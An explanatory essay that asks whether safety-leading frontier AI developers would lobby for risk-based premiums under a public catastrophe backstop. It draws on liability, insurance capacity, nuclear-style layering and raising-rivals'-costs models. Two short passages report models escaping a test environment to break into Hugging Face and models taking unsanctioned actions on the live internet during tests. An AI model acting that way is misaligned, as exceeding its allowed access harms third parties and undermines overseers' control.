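# Would safety-leading AI developers back risk-based backstop premiums to raise rivals' costs?

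## Frontier AI developers, catastrophic liability and a public backstop

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Courts can order such a company to pay for harm its models cause, and the harm from a powerful model could be very large. A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what developers and private insurers can cover. The United States has made such promises for nuclear power and terrorism, and several authors have proposed one for AI. In return, the government could charge developers a premium, with riskier developers paying more.

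If a public backstop charged premiums that rose with risk, an AI developer with stronger safety practices than its competitors would pay less than they would, and so might support the premiums out of self-interest. No AI backstop exists, and no developer appears to have asked publicly for such premiums, so whether one would support them can only be predicted. The answer depends on what developers could owe, what they could pay and what insurers will sell them.

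### When a developer owes more than it can pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it for copyright infringement, the largest known liability bill for an AI developer so far. Semafor reported in October 2025 that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Other claims concern physical harm. For example, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI.

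A newer kind of exposure appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with their safety guardrails switched off. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts the episode and notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at twelve months of fees, but that cap does not bind a company that never agreed to it. The damage was slight this time. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, cites specialist AI insurers who put the biggest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions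 of dollars. Those insurers sell cover against the same liabilities, and courts have settled few of the legal questions behind the estimate.

A party that cannot pay the full damages it might owe is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. A hypothetical developer is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that halves this chance would save the public an average of $5 billion a year (half a percent of $1 trillion). It would save the developer's owners only $500 million a year, because the most they can lose is the company. If the precaution costs $2 billion a year, owners who consider only their own money will skip it, even though the public would gain more than twice the cost.

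The same arithmetic gives the developer little reason to buy insurance. A premium equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, while the owners' expected loss without insurance is $1 billion, so they would be paying mainly to protect other people. This is why some people want to make insurance compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher and Turing Award winner, has urged governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, on the model of nuclear power.

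Compulsory insurance can restore some of the lost incentive to take precautions if the insurer charges careful firms less or requires precautions as a condition of the policy. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains why in a post about fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for also protecting the neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house that does not burn. An insurer that charges everyone the same and checks nothing weakens the incentive, because its customers can be careless at its expense, a problem economists call moral hazard.

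Real developers have more to lose than the invented one. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Shareholders with that much at stake have good reason to avoid a $300 billion accident. But that market value would do little to pay victims, because it would collapse on news of the accident, just when the company needed to sell shares or borrow. Anthropic has much less cash to draw on. The offering raised about $79.4 billion for the company itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Its commitments are larger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by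 April 2036 and another to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI by 2029. In the first half of 2026 the company lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic could probably survive a claim of several billion dollars, so the judgment-proof problem becomes serious only for the much larger losses that a backstop is meant to cover.

### What insurers will cover in late 2026

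Most American businesses carry general liability policies written before generative AI existed, and these are usually read as covering it because they don't exclude it. Insurers have sought to exclude AI-related damages, and state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of their requests, the technology news site The Information reported in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

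Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and not all have used one. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

These exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. The difficulty for developers is that specialized policies have low limits. The reinsurer Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million, Armilla AI offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, offers up to $50 million. Newer products are designed for smaller buyers. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell, on sale from January 2027, for small and medium-sized firms that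 use AI agents.

OpenAI has obtained more cover than these limits suggest. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that it had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors. The figure is a year old and came from unnamed people, but nothing suggests that the market has since grown tenfold or more, as developers would need. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that such cover doesn't exist.

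Two features of AI explain most of the shortage. First, many firms can suffer losses from the same defect. An insurer normally collects premiums from, say, ten thousand firms and pays the few that have an accident in a given year. If all ten thousand run the same model, one defect can produce ten thousand claims at once, more than the premiums can cover. Second, the insurer cannot see how a customer uses AI or whether its safeguards work, so it struggles to tell a careful firm from a careless one. Anyone who wants to charge developers according to their risk will face the same problem.

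In its October 2026 registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover the loss from a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The company also said that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms "or at all" (National Law Review). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that the filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit, and that insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement. Companies have a legal motive to list every conceivable risk before they sell shares, so the warning is not an estimate. But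 brokers and insurers, who have different motives, say much the same.

Private insurers may well come to cover ordinary AI losses. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will form, as one did for cyberattacks. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and even if limits for AI coverage grew from $50 million to $5 billion, a $100 billion accident would still be almost entirely uninsured.

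### How a layered backstop would work

The usual template is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which deals with accidents at American nuclear power plants. It draws on three sources of money in order. The plant operator's private insurance pays for the first part of a loss. All operators then contribute to an industry layer through assessments that fall due after an accident. The federal government is the third source, for losses beyond the first two.

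Suppose, for illustration, that each AI developer must cover the first $1 billion of damage it causes, and that developers must jointly cover the next $20 billion. If one developer's model causes $50 billion of damage, the developer and its insurers pay $1 billion, the developers as a group pay $20 billion and the government pays the remaining $29 billion. Because each developer helps pay for its competitors' accidents, all of them have an interest in one another's safety and in how the shared bill is divided.

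CSIS recommends an AI version of this scheme, following a July 2026 report by AIUC and co-authors from brokers, insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. That report suggested a first layer of roughly $500 million and a pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS prefers the nuclear model to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which government shares insurers' terrorism losses, because the AIUC report found that the terrorism program works in practice as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) also proposes three layers, with mandatory private insurance at the bottom and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) at the top, but its industry pool would instead absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe.

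The nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. A reactor accident happens at one known site, under one regulator, whereas a defective model could cause harm through thousands of businesses at once. A law would therefore have to define in advance which events count as an AI catastrophe and who certifies them. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but phase it in, since nobody yet has the loss data to calibrate one. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the CSIS paper, which may partly explain the paper's emphasis on verification and data.

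By late November 2026 these schemes were all still proposals. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that some industry officials had called for a government backstop, but Washington was focused on liability itself. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration in October as embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that officials of the president's AI task force wanted to ease liability so that companies would disclose more. Enforcing safety through liability would make a backstop more valuable to developers, while easing liability would make it less valuable. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data centers, frontier model safety, cybersecurity,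 workers' welfare, civil rights and national security as the likely priorities of the incoming Democratic majorities. The list does not include a liability backstop, and the law firm considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

### Flat and risk-based premiums

If the government covered the top layer of losses, it would have to decide what to charge. A flat premium is the same for every developer, while a risk-based premium rises with a developer's expected loss, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion covered loss is an expected loss of $20 million a year, and a 0.5 percent chance of the same loss is $100 million a year.

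Suppose two developers have those expected losses. The government needs $120 million a year to break even on average, and it can raise that amount either way.

| | Expected covered loss | Flat premium | Risk-based premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer developer | $20 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| Riskier developer | $100 million | $60 million | $100 million |

Under the flat premium, the safer developer pays $40 million a year more than its own risk costs, which subsidizes the riskier one. Switching to risk-based premiums ends the subsidy and opens an $80 million gap between two companies that used to pay the same. It also gives the riskier developer a stronger incentive to reduce its risk. If that developer cuts its expected loss from $100 million to $70 million, its risk-based premium falls by the full $30 million. A flat premium, recalculated to cover the new total of $90 million,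 falls to $45 million each, so the developer that reduced its risk saves only $15 million and its competitor saves the same amount.

### The hypothesis and what it needs

The hypothesis is that the safety leader, the developer whose practices rate best on a stated measure, will press government for risk-based backstop premiums because its rivals would pay more than it would. Economists call the general strategy raising rivals' costs, in which a firm gains by making its competitors' costs rise, even when its own rise too. Four conditions must hold for the prediction to come true.

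1. Whoever sets the premium must rate the leader as safer. A reputation for caution will not do, and the evidence is murky even for companies that stress safety. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic also restricts access to its strongest models on safety grounds, and the broker Gallagher Re has complained that restricted release leaves insurers unable to evaluate such models at all.

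2. The difference in premium must be big enough to matter. An $80 million gap would not be. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month for computing power, or some $100 million a day. Premiums would have to differ by billions of dollars a year before they weighed much on a frontier developer, and that requires either a much higher chance of catastrophe than in the example or a much larger sum under government cover.

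3. Rivals must be unable to close the gap soon. If a competitor can copy the leader's safeguards within a year, its premium drops and the leader's advantage goes with it. The public would be delighted with that result, but a company that had lobbied for the premium to gain an edge would have wasted its effort.

4. The leader must prefer risk-based premiums to its other options. It could do without a backstop and rely on the fact that its owners cannot lose more than the company. A flat premium might suit it if the cover were generous enough. It could also seek protection from lawsuits directly: a bill before the Ohio legislature would give developers whose systems pass an independent check a legal presumption against liability for the harms that the check covers. Like a risk-based premium, that would reward the developer with the better safeguards, and it would come without an annual bill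 from the government.

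## How a charge on every firm can leave one of them better off

A risk-based premium would cost the safety leader money, but the leader could still profit if the premium pushed up its rivals' prices, because it could then charge its own customers more or win some of theirs. Economists worked out in the 1980s when a firm gains from a charge that its rivals also pay, and paying less than they do is not enough to guarantee a gain.

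### A large firm and its smaller rivals

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a market in which one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms take it as given. Each small firm produces until the next unit would cost more to make than it would sell for. The demand that the small firms leave unmet at that price is the dominant firm's residual demand.

Suppose that at a price of $50 buyers want 1,500 units. The small firms supply 500 and the dominant firm sells the other 1,000. Each unit costs the dominant firm $25 to make, so it earns $25,000. A new rule then adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit and $2 to the dominant firm's. At $50 the small firms now supply only 300 units, which leaves buyers 200 short, so the price rises. If each extra dollar leads buyers to buy 20 fewer units and the small firms to supply 20 more, the shortage ends at $55. The dominant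 firm still sells 1,000 units but earns $28 on each, or $28,000 in total. It can earn another $90 by charging $53.50 and selling 1,060 units.

So the dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price it can get for its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. In the example, the price rose by $5 and the firm's cost by $2. If the rule had added $6 to the firm's cost, the firm would have been worse off, even though its rivals were paying $10.

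How far the price rises depends largely on the buyers. If they had kept buying the same amount, the price would have risen by the full $10. If they had all stopped buying at the smallest increase, the price would not have risen, and the dominant firm would have had nothing to offset its extra $2 in costs. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, add that the strategy is more likely to be profitable when the rule makes the small firms cut output sharply and costs the dominant firm little.

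Antitrust lawyers had long worried about predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until its competitors close and then raises its prices. This is expensive for a large firm, which loses money on more units than its victims do, and it pays off only if the victims leave and nobody replaces them. Salop and Scheffman wrote that "it is better to compete against high cost firms than low cost ones," and raising rivals' costs avoids both problems with predatory pricing. The small firms cut their output as soon as their costs go up, so the dominant firm profits immediately, whether or not any of them closes.

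A company can rarely add $10 to a competitor's costs on its own, but a government can, so Salop and Scheffman name regulation as one of the main ways to carry out the strategy. They mention a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs its sponsor next to nothing. In one version of their 1986 model, a single firm sets the level of regulation, which overstates any lobbyist's influence.

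Among Salop and Scheffman's examples, the *Pennington* case is closer to a risk-based premium than the product standard is. A large coal producer allegedly encouraged the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. Every mine paid the same wage, but the smaller ones used more labor per ton, so their costs rose more. Under a risk-based premium, every developer would pay the same price for each dollar of expected loss, but riskier developers would have more expected loss per sale. Salop and Scheffman find that a firm is more likely to profit from raising the price of an input the more of it rivals use per unit of output, relative to the firm's own use.

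### When higher costs for rivals bring no gain

Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), who advocate the theory, warn that a firm can easily hurt a competitor and gain nothing. Their law review article, *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposes that courts ask whether a firm's conduct significantly raises its rivals' costs and, if so, whether the firm can then raise its own price. Sometimes the cost increase is too small to matter, as when an input doubles in price from $1 to $2 but the other inputs cost $1,000. In other cases, competitors whose costs have not changed, including new entrants, will expand to serve the customers the injured firms drop, unless something such as a shortage of capacity prevents them. An AI developer not subject to the law that sets the premium could do the same.

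The standard example is Alcoa, which allegedly paid electric utilities not to supply other aluminum makers, while buying no electricity from those utilities itself. In his 1990 article *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, Donald Boudreaux doubts that such schemes can work, because suppliers gain by telling their other customers, who can then bid too. If one firm offers a supplier $50 a unit to cut off its rivals, a rival can offer $51 to have the first firm cut off instead. Continued bidding makes the suppliers richer and leaves no buyer with an advantage.

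Krattenmaker and Salop answered an earlier form of this objection in *Exclusion and Antitrust* (1987). If rivals have to pay suppliers to avoid exclusion, the payments themselves raise the rivals' costs. The consumers who will pay the higher prices don't take part in the bidding, so the bids leave out much of the harm. Boudreaux replies that the firm that started the bidding has to pay too. His argument is the stronger one where every firm can bid on equal terms, as in his example of orange juice makers competing for oranges.

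His objection has much less force against a charge set by law, since a riskier developer could not pay a supplier to be let off its premium. Krattenmaker and Salop concede that firms seldom buy the bare right to exclude a rival, and say that the cases apart from Alcoa mainly involve misuse of government processes. But the bidding then moves to the legislature, where the company that would pay the higher premium can hire lobbyists too. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) treat the fight over a rule as this kind of bidding in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*.

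Wesley Liebeler, a law professor who criticized Krattenmaker and Salop in the same magazine issue, objected that someone's costs will be higher however a court rules. The same is true of a catastrophe premium, which shifts the expected loss from the public to the developer. Salop and Scheffman's accounting of who wins and loses includes a term for effects outside the market, which they expected to be unimportant for most regulation of a single industry. With AI catastrophes, those effects are the reason for having a premium. A developer could therefore lobby for one to gain an advantage over its rivals and still be right about the policy.

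### Two developers choosing how much to sell

Frontier AI has several large developers that watch one another, so a model with two comparable firms fits it better than one with a dominant firm and many small ones. In the simplest such model, the Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the total sets the price. This suits industries where firms commit to capacity well in advance, as AI developers do when they sign long contracts for computing power.

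Let the price be a − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold and a is the price at which nobody buys. Firm 1 is the safer developer and has a cost of c₁ per unit. Firm 2 is the riskier one, with a cost of c₂. Firm 1's profit is its margin times its sales:

(a − q₁ − q₂ − c₁) × q₁

For any given q₂, this is largest when q₁ = (a − q₂ − c₁)/2. In the same way, firm 2's best choice is q₂ = (a − q₁ − c₂)/2. Solving the two equations together gives

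q₁ = (a − 2c₁ + c₂)/3

At these quantities firm 1's margin also equals q₁, so its profit is q₁ squared. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) uses the same formula, with an extra term for how steeply the price falls as sales grow.

A per-use charge adds t₁ to firm 1's cost for each unit it sells and t₂ to firm 2's, so the top of the fraction changes by t₂ − 2t₁. Firm 1 therefore gains only if its rival's charge is more than twice its own. The reason is the one Salop and Scheffman gave. If firm 1 keeps its sales unchanged, firm 2 cuts its own by half of t₂, and the price rises by the same amount. Firm 1's cost per unit rises by t₁, so it gains if half of t₂ is more than t₁.

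With a = 100 and both costs at 40, each firm sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400. The table shows what happens under three sets of charges that each add up to 12.

| Charge per unit: safer firm, riskier firm | Price | Units sold: safer, riskier | Safer firm's profit | Riskier firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20, 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 and 6 (flat) | 64 | 18, 18 | 324 | 324 |
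| 5 and 7 | 64 | 19, 17 | 361 | 289 |
| 2 and 10 | 64 | 22, 14 | 484 | 196 |

Customers pay 64 whenever there are charges, because the price depends only on the sum of the two charges. The split between the firms determines which firm makes the sales.

In the third row, the safer firm pays 5 and its rival pays 7. The safer firm earns 361, which is more than the 324 it would earn under a flat charge of 6 but less than the 400 it would earn with no charge. When the two charges add up to 12, the safer firm prefers risk-based charges to flat ones if its own charge is below 6, but prefers them to no charge only if its own is below 4. A developer that says premiums should be risk-based may therefore not want premiums at all. If its own charge would be between 4 and 6, it could sincerely tell a legislature that premiums should reflect risk while hoping that the bill fails.

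How much each firm has at stake also depends on the alternative to risk-based charges. If the choice is between risk-based charges of 2 and 10 and no charge, the safer firm stands to gain 84 and the riskier firm to lose 204. If legislators have already settled on a premium and are choosing between those charges and a flat 6, the safer firm gains 160 from the risk-based version and the riskier firm loses 128. To the extent that the firm with more money at stake tends to prevail, the safer firm is in a stronger position once a premium looks inevitable. A safety leader might reasonably stay out of the debate over whether to have a backstop and lobby hard over how to price it.

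Whoever pays for accidents also pays less under risk-based charges than under a flat charge. If each sale causes average harm of 2 at the safer firm and 10 at the riskier one, expected harm is 240 with no charge and 216 with the flat charge. It falls to 184 with the risk-based charges because buyers move from the riskier firm to the safer one. Both premiums collect exactly enough to cover the harm that remains.

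With more than two firms, the condition is that the rivals' charges must add up to more than n times the leader's own, where n is the number of active firms, including the leader. Among five developers, the other four would have to pay on average more than 1.25 times the leader's charge. That is less than double, but it is an average across all four rivals. If only one of them is riskier than the leader and the other three pay the same charge as the leader, the riskier one must again pay more than twice as much.

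The leader is less likely to gain from the charge if some rivals are exempt. Suppose the leader pays 4 and its riskier rival pays 10. If they are the only two firms, the leader's profit rises from 400 to 427. Now add a third firm that has the same costs but is exempt. Without charges, each of the three firms would earn 225. With them, the leader earns 210 and the exempt firm earns 342. The exempt firm picks up the business that the riskier firm loses, as Krattenmaker and Salop warned.

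The factor of two comes from assuming that firms choose quantities. If they sold identical products and competed only on price, any charge lower than its rival's would leave the safer firm better off. Without the charges, firms with equal costs would undercut each other until neither made a profit. With charges of 5 and 7, the safer firm could price just below its rival's cost of 47, sell 53 units and keep about 2 on each, for a profit of roughly 106. AI models are not identical, and a developer short of computing power cannot take every customer from a rival by cutting its price slightly, so the truth probably lies between the two models. The safer firm might therefore gain even if its rival's charge were less than double its own, but nobody can say how much less without knowing how readily customers switch.

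### A fixed bill instead of a charge per use

The result changes if each developer owes a lump-sum charge, a fixed amount every year however much it sells. Selling one more unit doesn't raise the charge, so the charge doesn't affect how much either firm chooses to sell. If the riskier firm owed 100 a year, each firm would still sell 20 units at a price of 60. The riskier firm would keep 300, and the safer firm would earn 400 less its own charge, so the safer firm would gain nothing from its rival's larger bill.

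A bill above 400 would make the riskier firm lose money by staying. If it leaves, the safer firm has the market to itself, sells 30 units at a price of 70 and earns 900 before paying its own charge. The safer firm would accept a bill of up to 500 to reach that position.

The charge does not have to be risk-based. If both firms owe 450 and the riskier one leaves, the safer one ends up with 450, which is more than the 400 it earned with no charge. Hviid and Olczak show that this works in a wide range of models, and that the firm that gains can owe more than the rival it drives out or have somewhat higher running costs. They contrast this with charges that grow with output, which typically don't benefit a firm whose own costs rise as much as its rivals'. Survival under a fixed charge depends on being able to keep paying it, so the survivor might be the safest developer or just the one with the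 most patient investors.

When two identical firms face the same bill, it isn't obvious which one would leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that the firm that raised everyone's costs has shown it means to stay, since doing so would have been foolish if it planned to leave. If the rival believes this and expects the first firm to sell 30 units, it can earn at most 225 before the bill by staying, so a bill slightly above 225 would drive it out. The argument assumes that each firm can predict the other's behavior perfectly, and it carries less weight when a government sets the bill and the lobbying firm cannot be sure how large it will be.

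Frontier developers can run up heavy losses and still raise money, as Anthropic did when it went public. A rival with investors that patient won't close over a premium of $100 million a year, which is what the riskier developer paid in the earlier example. A fixed premium would take $100 million from the company without affecting competition. If the same amount were spread across every use of its models, it would shift competition slightly in the safer developer's favor.

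Some designs mix the two kinds of charge, and they can benefit both firms. Suppose each firm pays a flat charge of 6 on every unit after its first 15. An extra unit now costs 46, so each firm sells 18 units at a price of 64, just as it would under the ordinary flat charge. But it pays the charge on only three units, so its profit is 414, more than it earned with no charge. The charge leads both firms to sell less, as members of a cartel would agree to do, but costs them little. Salop and Scheffman described such cases as "more collusive than predatory." The gain depends on barriers that keep new firms out. If AI premiums exempted the first part of each developer's sales, even the riskier developers might support them, and their support would not show that the premiums were making anyone safer.

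### What free cover does to competition

The charges considered so far give the firms that pay them nothing in return. A backstop would also relieve developers of liability, which can hurt the safety leader.

Suppose there is no backstop and courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. Each unit sold brings an expected liability cost of 2 for the safer firm and 10 for the riskier one. These costs affect profits in the same way as the charges in the table, so the safer firm already profits from its record, earning 484 to the riskier firm's 196. If the government then covers all these losses for free, both firms earn 400, which is 84 less for the safer firm and 204 more for the riskier one.

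If the government instead charges a flat premium of 6 for the cover, the safer firm's profit falls to 324. Risk-based premiums of 2 for the safer firm and 10 for its rival return that profit to 484, its level before the backstop. So a safety leader whose rivals expect to pay for the harm they cause has no competitive reason to ask for any backstop. If Congress were about to create one anyway, the leader would have a strong reason to insist on risk-based pricing, but only to keep an advantage it already had.

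All this assumes that the riskier firm expected to pay for its liability. If it is judgment-proof and ignores the liability when it sets its prices, its expected liability cost is close to zero, while the safer firm, which has more to lose, still counts 2 per unit. Without a backstop, the safer firm then earns about 348, less than the riskier firm's 427. Free cover would raise the safer firm's profit to 400 by removing a cost that only it was taking into account. A risk-based premium would raise it to 484, because the riskier firm would have to pay its 10 per unit before any accident, when it still has the money.

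In this model, free cover hurts the safer firm only if the rival's expected liability cost was more than twice its own, or above 4 in the example. That might well be true for accidents of a few hundred million dollars, which large developers can pay for. Developers have little reason to price in the much larger losses that a backstop would cover, so free cover for those losses would change competition very little. A risk-based premium for that cover would be a new cost for every developer, and the safety leader would gain only if its rival's premium were more than twice its own.

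### Poor substitutes, growing demand and rivals that improve

The two firms in the example sell identical products. If customers see the products as poor substitutes, a rival's higher price sends fewer of them to the safer firm. Suppose that each unit one firm sells lowers the other's price by only half as much as it lowers its own. The safer firm then gains only if the riskier firm's charge is more than four times its own, rather than more than twice. Charges of 2 and 10 still meet this condition, but they raise the safer firm's profit only from 576 to 589, about 2 percent, compared with 21 percent when the products are identical. A company that has spent a year building its software around one developer's model will not switch because another developer's prices have changed a little. Premiums would win the safety leader the most business among customers who can change models with a line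 of code.

Strong demand can remove the safer firm's gain. Suppose demand grows until the price is 130 − Q, and each firm has only enough computing power to sell 20 units. The price is then 90. The riskier firm makes 50 on each unit, so it still sells all 20 when charged 10 per unit, and the price doesn't rise. The safer firm pays its own charge of 2 per unit and ends with 960 instead of 1,000. The size of the largest developers' computing contracts suggests that at least some of them are in roughly this position. The theory would apply better if developers had spare capacity and had to take customers from one another.

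A riskier firm's obvious response to a risk-based premium is to become safer, and Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that their models leave out how rivals might respond. If the riskier firm cuts its charge from 10 to 4, the safer firm's profit falls back to 400. If it cuts its charge to 2, matching the safer firm's, both earn about 374, and the safer firm would be better off with no premium.

Leaving aside interest and the cost of lobbying, the safer firm gains enough from one year with its charge at 2 and the riskier firm's at 10 to cover its losses from about three years with both charges at 2. If the premium lasted longer than that after the advantage ended, the safer firm would be worse off overall. The riskier firm would earn 178 more each year by cutting its charge from 10 to 2, more than twice the 84 that the safer firm gains from the difference, so it has a stronger reason to close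 the gap than the safer firm has to preserve it.

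## How developers would be rated, and whether the safety leader would pay less

A safety leader profits from risk-based premiums only if its rivals pay much more than it does, and whether they would depends on how the government measures risk. The American nuclear industry has used two methods side by side. For federal cover under the Price-Anderson Act, the government charged each plant a fixed rate multiplied by its maximum power output. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) points out that an operator could lower this fee only by choosing a smaller reactor before building it, so running a plant carefully did not reduce the fee. The plants also buy private cover from American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect them regularly and adjust each premium according to what they find (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*).

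The proposals for AI divide in the same way. An exposure-based rating is based on how much damage a developer's models could do, usually estimated from the company's size or computing power. A practice-based rating is based on how careful the developer is. If the largest developer is also the most careful, it would pay the highest premium under an exposure-based rating and the lowest under a practice-based one.

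### Charging by size

Size is easier to measure. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) suggests a formula based on a company's computing power, its AI revenue and the number of parameters (values learned in training) in its models. Trout (2024) proposes using "effective compute," the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by a factor for the training method's efficiency, which a government agency would estimate.

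Developers can game these measures by leaving things out of the count. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. If the large model took 100 units of computing power and the small one took 5, the developer could sell the small model and report 5. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the resources the developer used to produce the final system.

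Even an honest count can misstate a model's risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that risk also comes from the computing power used to run a model and from its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. It adds that rules tied to training compute may go out of date quickly, so it favors regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models. Friedman similarly objects to safety rules with a fixed parameter threshold, because new designs may become dangerous at smaller sizes. His own formula would have the same weakness unless someone kept revising it.

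A premium based on revenue would not improve the safety leader's competitive position. If every developer pays 0.1 percent of its AI revenue, the largest pays the most in total, but each pays the same amount per dollar of sales. That is a flat per-use charge, which lowers both firms' profits in the two-firm model. A premium based on training compute could create a cost gap, because developers that train large models and sell little would pay the most per dollar of sales. But it would favor whichever company sold the most per unit of training compute, which might not be the safest.

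### Paying for someone else's accident

Friedman would apply his formula after an accident. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other developers would have to pay the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. This arrangement is modeled on state guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of one that has failed. In the simplest version, the developer at fault must spend everything it has before the others owe anything, so it still has a reason to be careful.

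As with the industry layer of the nuclear scheme, each developer would gain from its competitors' safety. Suppose a rival has a 0.4 percent chance each year of an accident that would leave $20 billion unpaid, and another developer would owe half of that. The rival's risk costs that developer an average of $40 million a year. If the developer has a safety tool that would halve the rival's risk, giving the tool away would save it an average of $20 million a year. Friedman expects developers to share such tools, agree on common safety practices and accept outside audits. He would write an antitrust exemption into the law if they needed one. He acknowledges that all this depends on courts holding developers liable.

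A safety leader in this position would want its rivals to become safer rather than to face higher costs, and it might pay more than they do. Suppose developer A has half the industry's revenue and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an accident, B has 30 percent of the revenue and a 0.2 percent chance, and C has 20 percent and a 0.4 percent chance. Any accident would leave $20 billion unpaid. The table shows what each developer should expect to pay in an average year, in millions of dollars, under four arrangements that all raise $140 million.

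| | A: largest and safest | B | C: smallest and riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium equal to expected loss | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Premium proportional to revenue | 70 | 42 | 28 |
| Shared liability, divided by revenue | 79 | 42 | 19 |
| Shared liability, divided by risk | 35 | 60 | 45 |

Under a premium equal to expected loss, C pays four times as much as A in total and ten times as much per dollar of sales. When the developers share liability in proportion to revenue, A pays four times as much as C. If C has the accident, A and B divide the $20 billion in the ratio 50 to 30, so A owes $12.5 billion. At a 0.4 percent chance, A's expected cost is $50 million a year, and the chance of an accident at B adds another $29 million.

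Size is only part of the reason. Developers in the pool pay for one another's accidents but not their own, so the safest developer, A, has the riskiest partners. Even if the developers split every bill equally, A would expect to pay $60 million and C only $30 million. Dividing the bill according to actual risk lowers A's cost to $35 million, but C then pays less than B, although C is twice as likely to have an accident.

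Friedman writes that a safer firm would owe less, but the inputs he lists all measure size, so a developer that improved its safeguards without shrinking would get no reduction. A safety leader would do much better with a premium paid in advance and based on its own risk, if anyone could estimate that risk.

### Asking experts, and paying them to be honest

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the government would cover AI catastrophes that no insurer will, and every developer would have to pay a fee before each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on the cost and likelihood of each kind of disaster. A government agency would estimate the cost, and the people who know most about the risks, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood.

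Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to estimate losses from AI catastrophes the way it does for terrorism. Each year the U.S. Treasury requires insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Estimated losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. A similar exercise for AI would help decide how large a backstop should be, but it would not rank developers, because insurers estimate losses for one given event and the Treasury receives only anonymous totals.

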